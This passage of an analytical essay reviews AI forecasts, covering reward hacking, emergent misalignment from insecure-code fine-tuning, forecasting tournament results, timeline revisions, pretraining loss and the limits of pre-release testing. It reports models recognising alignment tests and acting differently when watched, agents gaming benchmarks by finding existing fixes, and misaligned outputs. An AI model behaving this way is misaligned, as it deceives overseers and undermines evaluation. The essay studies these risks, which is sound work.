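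Amodei and colleagues were right that reward hacking would persist, and it has moved from video games into commercial products. Nobody has shown that it has become more common, and the rates cannot be compared because the systems of 2016 could not have attempted the tasks these products perform. A fair assessment of the researchers' foresight would also have to cover the four other problems in their paper, including harmful side effects.

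### Reassurances

The same paper states the belief that AI was likely to be "overwhelmingly beneficial for humanity". This is even harder to grade because it comes with no date or measure of benefit. Someone could keep believing it through almost any series of accidents by expecting the benefits to come later.

In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, predicted dramatic progress by AI in mathematics. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of claims about AI, called the forecast "pure fantasy", according to Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Marcus turned out to be wrong within about a year. AI seems to have solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions that each carry a prize of a million dollars, in September 2026, though Todd notes that formal validation could take several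 years. By October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

Many others made forecasts similar to Marcus's. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences estimated when AI would solve a problem of this kind. Their median answer was about 2054. Todd, who writes about AI and expected fast progress, had given it a 7 per cent chance of happening by the end of 2027.

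These errors were about how quickly AI would become capable. They are little evidence of whether capable systems will behave well, and someone who was wrong about the mathematics could still be right that AI is controllable.

In March 2025 Todd wrote that most of the economy would probably carry on as normal for a while. This has held up so far: by October 2026, AI had had no large effect on economic output or employment. A sudden jump in unemployment in 2025 would have counted against the forecast. But "for a while" has no end date, so the forecast becomes harder to judge each year.

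### Emergent misalignment

In February 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues published a result that almost nobody had forecast. They further trained existing language models on insecure code, meaning code with flaws that an attacker could use, and asked them about subjects unrelated to programming. Some answers contained encouragement to self-harm, sexist claims or statements that AI should enslave humans. The researchers called this emergent misalignment because the training examples contained no such statements.

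According to the follow-up study *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, the effect appeared in several models and was especially strong in GPT-4o and, among models anyone can download, Qwen-Coder-32B. Training on lists of numbers with sinister associations also produced the effect. In a repeat of the insecure-code experiment, Qwen-Coder-32B gave misaligned answers about 6 per cent of the time.

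Before publishing, Betley and colleagues asked experts what they expected such an experiment to show, and the answers confirmed that the result was highly unexpected. This is better evidence of surprise than most fields have, because the researchers collected the predictions before the experts knew the result. People who already know a result easily believe they would have predicted it.

The discovery also depended on chance. One of the researchers writes in *finding emergent misalignment* that the team was very lucky, because the discovery took several separate steps, any of which could easily not have happened. The effect could have gone unnoticed for much longer in models that people were already using.

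Critics object that the highest rates came from questions the researchers had picked by hand, or from prompts that resembled the training data, and that a rate of 5 or 6 per cent is unremarkable. This is a fair warning against quoting the highest figures, but the result still seems important. The experts were surprised that training on code affected answers about other subjects at all, and 6 per cent would be a very high rate of such answers in a product with millions of users.

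Later experiments make it unlikely that the effect was a quirk of one model. In the talk *Emergent Misalignment*, Evans reported that it was stronger in the newer GPT-4.1, persisted in models that reason before they answer, and appeared in models that had not yet been trained on people's preferences. Evans suggested that the training rewards malicious behaviour in one area and does nothing to keep the model well behaved elsewhere. He proposed this explanation after seeing the result, so it still needs to be tested on new predictions.

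### The 2022 forecasting tournament

Forecasts with numbers and deadlines are easier to grade. In 2022, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked 169 people for probabilities on 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear weapons and pandemics. Some were experts in these subjects and others were superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the first 38 questions with known answers. On four questions about AI, the two groups had given these probabilities to what actually happened:

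| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

An event that a forecaster rated at 21 per cent can happen without the forecaster having made a mistake, but four unlikely outcomes together are harder to attribute to chance. If the outcomes were independent, the experts' figures would imply about a 1 in 500 chance of all four happening, and the superforecasters' figures about 1 in 30,000. But a general improvement in language models would raise all the scores at once, so the outcomes are not independent. The forecasters may therefore have made one large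 mistake about the pace of AI rather than four separate ones.

The superforecasters and experts overestimated progress in two other technologies. The superforecasters' median forecast for the cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity in 2024 was $4.50 per kilogram and the experts' was $3.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. The superforecasters also expected machines to be removing 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by then, and the experts expected 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million.

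Across all 38 questions, the experts and the superforecasters were about equally accurate, and both did much better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. These rules had an advantage because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than a single person's forecasts, but it still did not beat extending the trend.

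The institute found no consistent link between accuracy on the short-term questions and beliefs about long-term risk, so these scores don't show whose views on human extinction to trust. People who had underestimated AI in 2022 were not reliably more or less worried about it than others.

### Forecasts about pace since 2025

Later forecasters knew about these errors, but many still underestimated AI progress. In August 2025 Todd predicted that AI would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. Most forecasts on the same panel were lower. AI scored 40 per cent by the end of 2025 and 94 per cent by September 2026. Todd had been unsure whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, and often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one.

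According to Todd, the leaders of AI companies were mostly a little too optimistic. Developments they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

*AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario from a small forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, also overestimated the pace of progress. It describes AI taking over AI research during 2027 and contains many measurable predictions. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that progress on its quantitative measures in 2025 had run at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. With more data, they later raised this to about 75 per cent. They judged most of the qualitative predictions to be on pace, but they were grading their own scenario and may have been lenient. The scenario's revenue forecast was too low. It had the largest AI company earning at a rate of $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic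 was earning at a rate of about $65 billion.

The AI Futures Project has revised its forecasts several times in 2026. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid 2028. This milestone is the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) changed little in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* and reported feeling somewhat more confident.

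Less than three months later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) made a much larger change in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. From these figures, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model had implied less than a 4 per cent chance of a speed-up that large by November.

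Kokotajlo, the member who expected the fastest progress, had given even odds that AI could replace the best human AI researchers before 2029. All the members now think this will probably happen in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development. They could not determine why their model had been wrong.

This revision is evidence of an error only if METR's estimate is right, and the blogger nostalgebraist doubts its explanation. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that began in 2024, points out that OpenAI's models started to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced models that reason at length. Anthropic's models sped up similarly in late 2025. On this view, each company sped up once, by adopting the same technique at different times, and AI's help with research need not explain either change. If so, Anthropic's progress could continue at its new speed without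 accelerating further.

The new forecast will be easy to check at the end of 2027 if companies carry on as they are. If they agree to slow down, it will go untested, just as the forecast about toads in the Pilbara would if a barrier in Western Australia kept the toads out.

### The break in OpenAI's pretraining loss

Another surprise about pace came from data that OpenAI released in November 2026. In pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, the model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. If it gives the token that comes next a probability of *p*, its loss on that token is −ln *p*. The average of this over a long text is the pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero.

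Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published the loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5 on a sample of the company's own code and proposed that AI companies use this measure in shared safety standards. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, fitted two straight lines to the data, with a break in February 2026:

| Period | Fall in loss per year | Yearly gain in the typical probability of the right token |
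|---|---|---|
| 2022 to early 2026 | 0.022 | about 2% |
| Since February 2026 | 0.156 | about 17% |

If the logarithms are natural, then by definition lowering the average loss by *L* multiplies the geometric mean of the probabilities by *e*^*L*, which gives the last column. At the new rate, the loss falls as much in nine months as it did in five years at the old rate. Anyone who extended the earlier trend, the rule that did so well in the 2022 tournament, would have missed the change.

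The size of the acceleration is uncertain, because the lines are fitted to only 13 models. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, gives METR's estimate as four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that the sample of code was small, and that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape may come from how OpenAI measured it.

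The break may also have a mundane explanation. In *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had struggled to scale up its pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the company was catching up, and the fast rate might not last.

A faster fall in loss also does not mean that abilities grew seven times faster. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) explains that the loss does not reflect the reinforcement learning after pretraining, in which models learn to solve science problems and write code. OpenAI's loss hardly changed in the nearly three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although the models became far more capable. Techkoll reports that METR found no matching break in two broad indices of ability. The loss data therefore show a large error about one component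 of progress, but they show much less about its overall speed.

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky said that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss. Even someone who had forecast the loss perfectly would have had to guess what the models could do.

### What tests before release can predict

Testing an AI model before release is the closest equivalent to screening a plant at the border. The tester usually wants to predict how often the model will behave badly, since it may do so in only a few conversations.

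Even an accurate test can be too small to detect a rare harm that will occur many times in use. Suppose that a model does something harmful in one request out of 100,000, and that a developer tests it on 10,000 realistic requests. The chance that the developer sees no harm is about 90 per cent. If users then make 100 million requests, the model will cause harm about 1,000 times.

A larger problem arises if a model can detect that it is being tested. Amodei and colleagues anticipated this in 2016, when they proposed "trip wires", deliberate weaknesses that a well-behaved system would leave alone. They warned that a sufficiently capable system might detect the trip wires and cause harm in less obvious ways. The first part of that warning is coming true. METR's *Notes* describe a November 2026 study by Uzay Girit, Kaivu Hariharan and Leni Shor of 19 tests of alignment (whether a model behaves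 as its developers intend) and 36 tests of ability. Recent models increasingly distinguished the alignment tests from the ability tests, often because the setting looked fake or the task looked like a trap.

Suppose that a model misbehaves at a rate *r* when it believes a situation is real, recognises a share *q* of tests, and behaves perfectly in those. The tests will show a rate of *r* × (1 − *q*). If the model recognises nine tests in ten, they will understate the true rate by a factor of ten, and running more of the same tests will not correct the error. Nor can the developer calculate the true rate from the test results without knowing *q* and how the model's behaviour changes when it recognises a test.

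Recognising a test does not always make a model behave better. Some of the models in Gui's study worked out that they were in a benchmark and went on searching for the answers anyway. The effect could therefore be smaller than the calculation suggests, and it probably differs between models. Anthropic acknowledged in November 2026 that a model's suspicion of being tested makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict.

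One remedy is to make the tests more like real use. OpenAI has worked on evaluations built from records of how people use its models. These should be harder to recognise as tests than invented scenarios, and their results can be used to forecast how often a new model will misbehave after release. But past requests cannot show what people will ask for once a new model can do more, and they include few of the rare situations in which a mistake would be worst.

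Tests of ability have a related weakness, because a solution can pass without being good enough to use. METR's researchers found in March 2026 that software maintainers would reject about half of the solutions by recent AI agents that had passed the automated tests in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark. A pass therefore had a predictive value of only about 50 per cent for whether maintainers would accept a solution. Reward hacking can inflate scores further. Gui cites a report by the software company Cursor that one leading model had found existing fixes in most of the tasks it solved, and that its score fell substantially once it could no longer reach them.

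Agreement between different tests is a better sign. Two Claude models from 2025 had no recorded exploits in the *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, and a later Claude model hardly searched for answers in Gui's study, which used different tasks. These results suggest that a low rate in one test can carry over to another, at least for similar models and similar work. They do not show that it carries over to real use, where users give vaguer instructions and nobody records every step.

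To measure how accurate a forecast is, a developer would have to publish a predicted rate before release and then count the behaviour in a random sample of real conversations. Relying on users' complaints would miss most quiet failures. The developer would also have to count before correcting the model, because a quick fix lowers the observed rate and makes a good forecast look too pessimistic.

Even this procedure would cover only the kinds of misbehaviour someone had thought to count. If Betley and colleagues had tested their models only on programming, they would have found the insecure code they expected and missed the misbehaviour outside programming.
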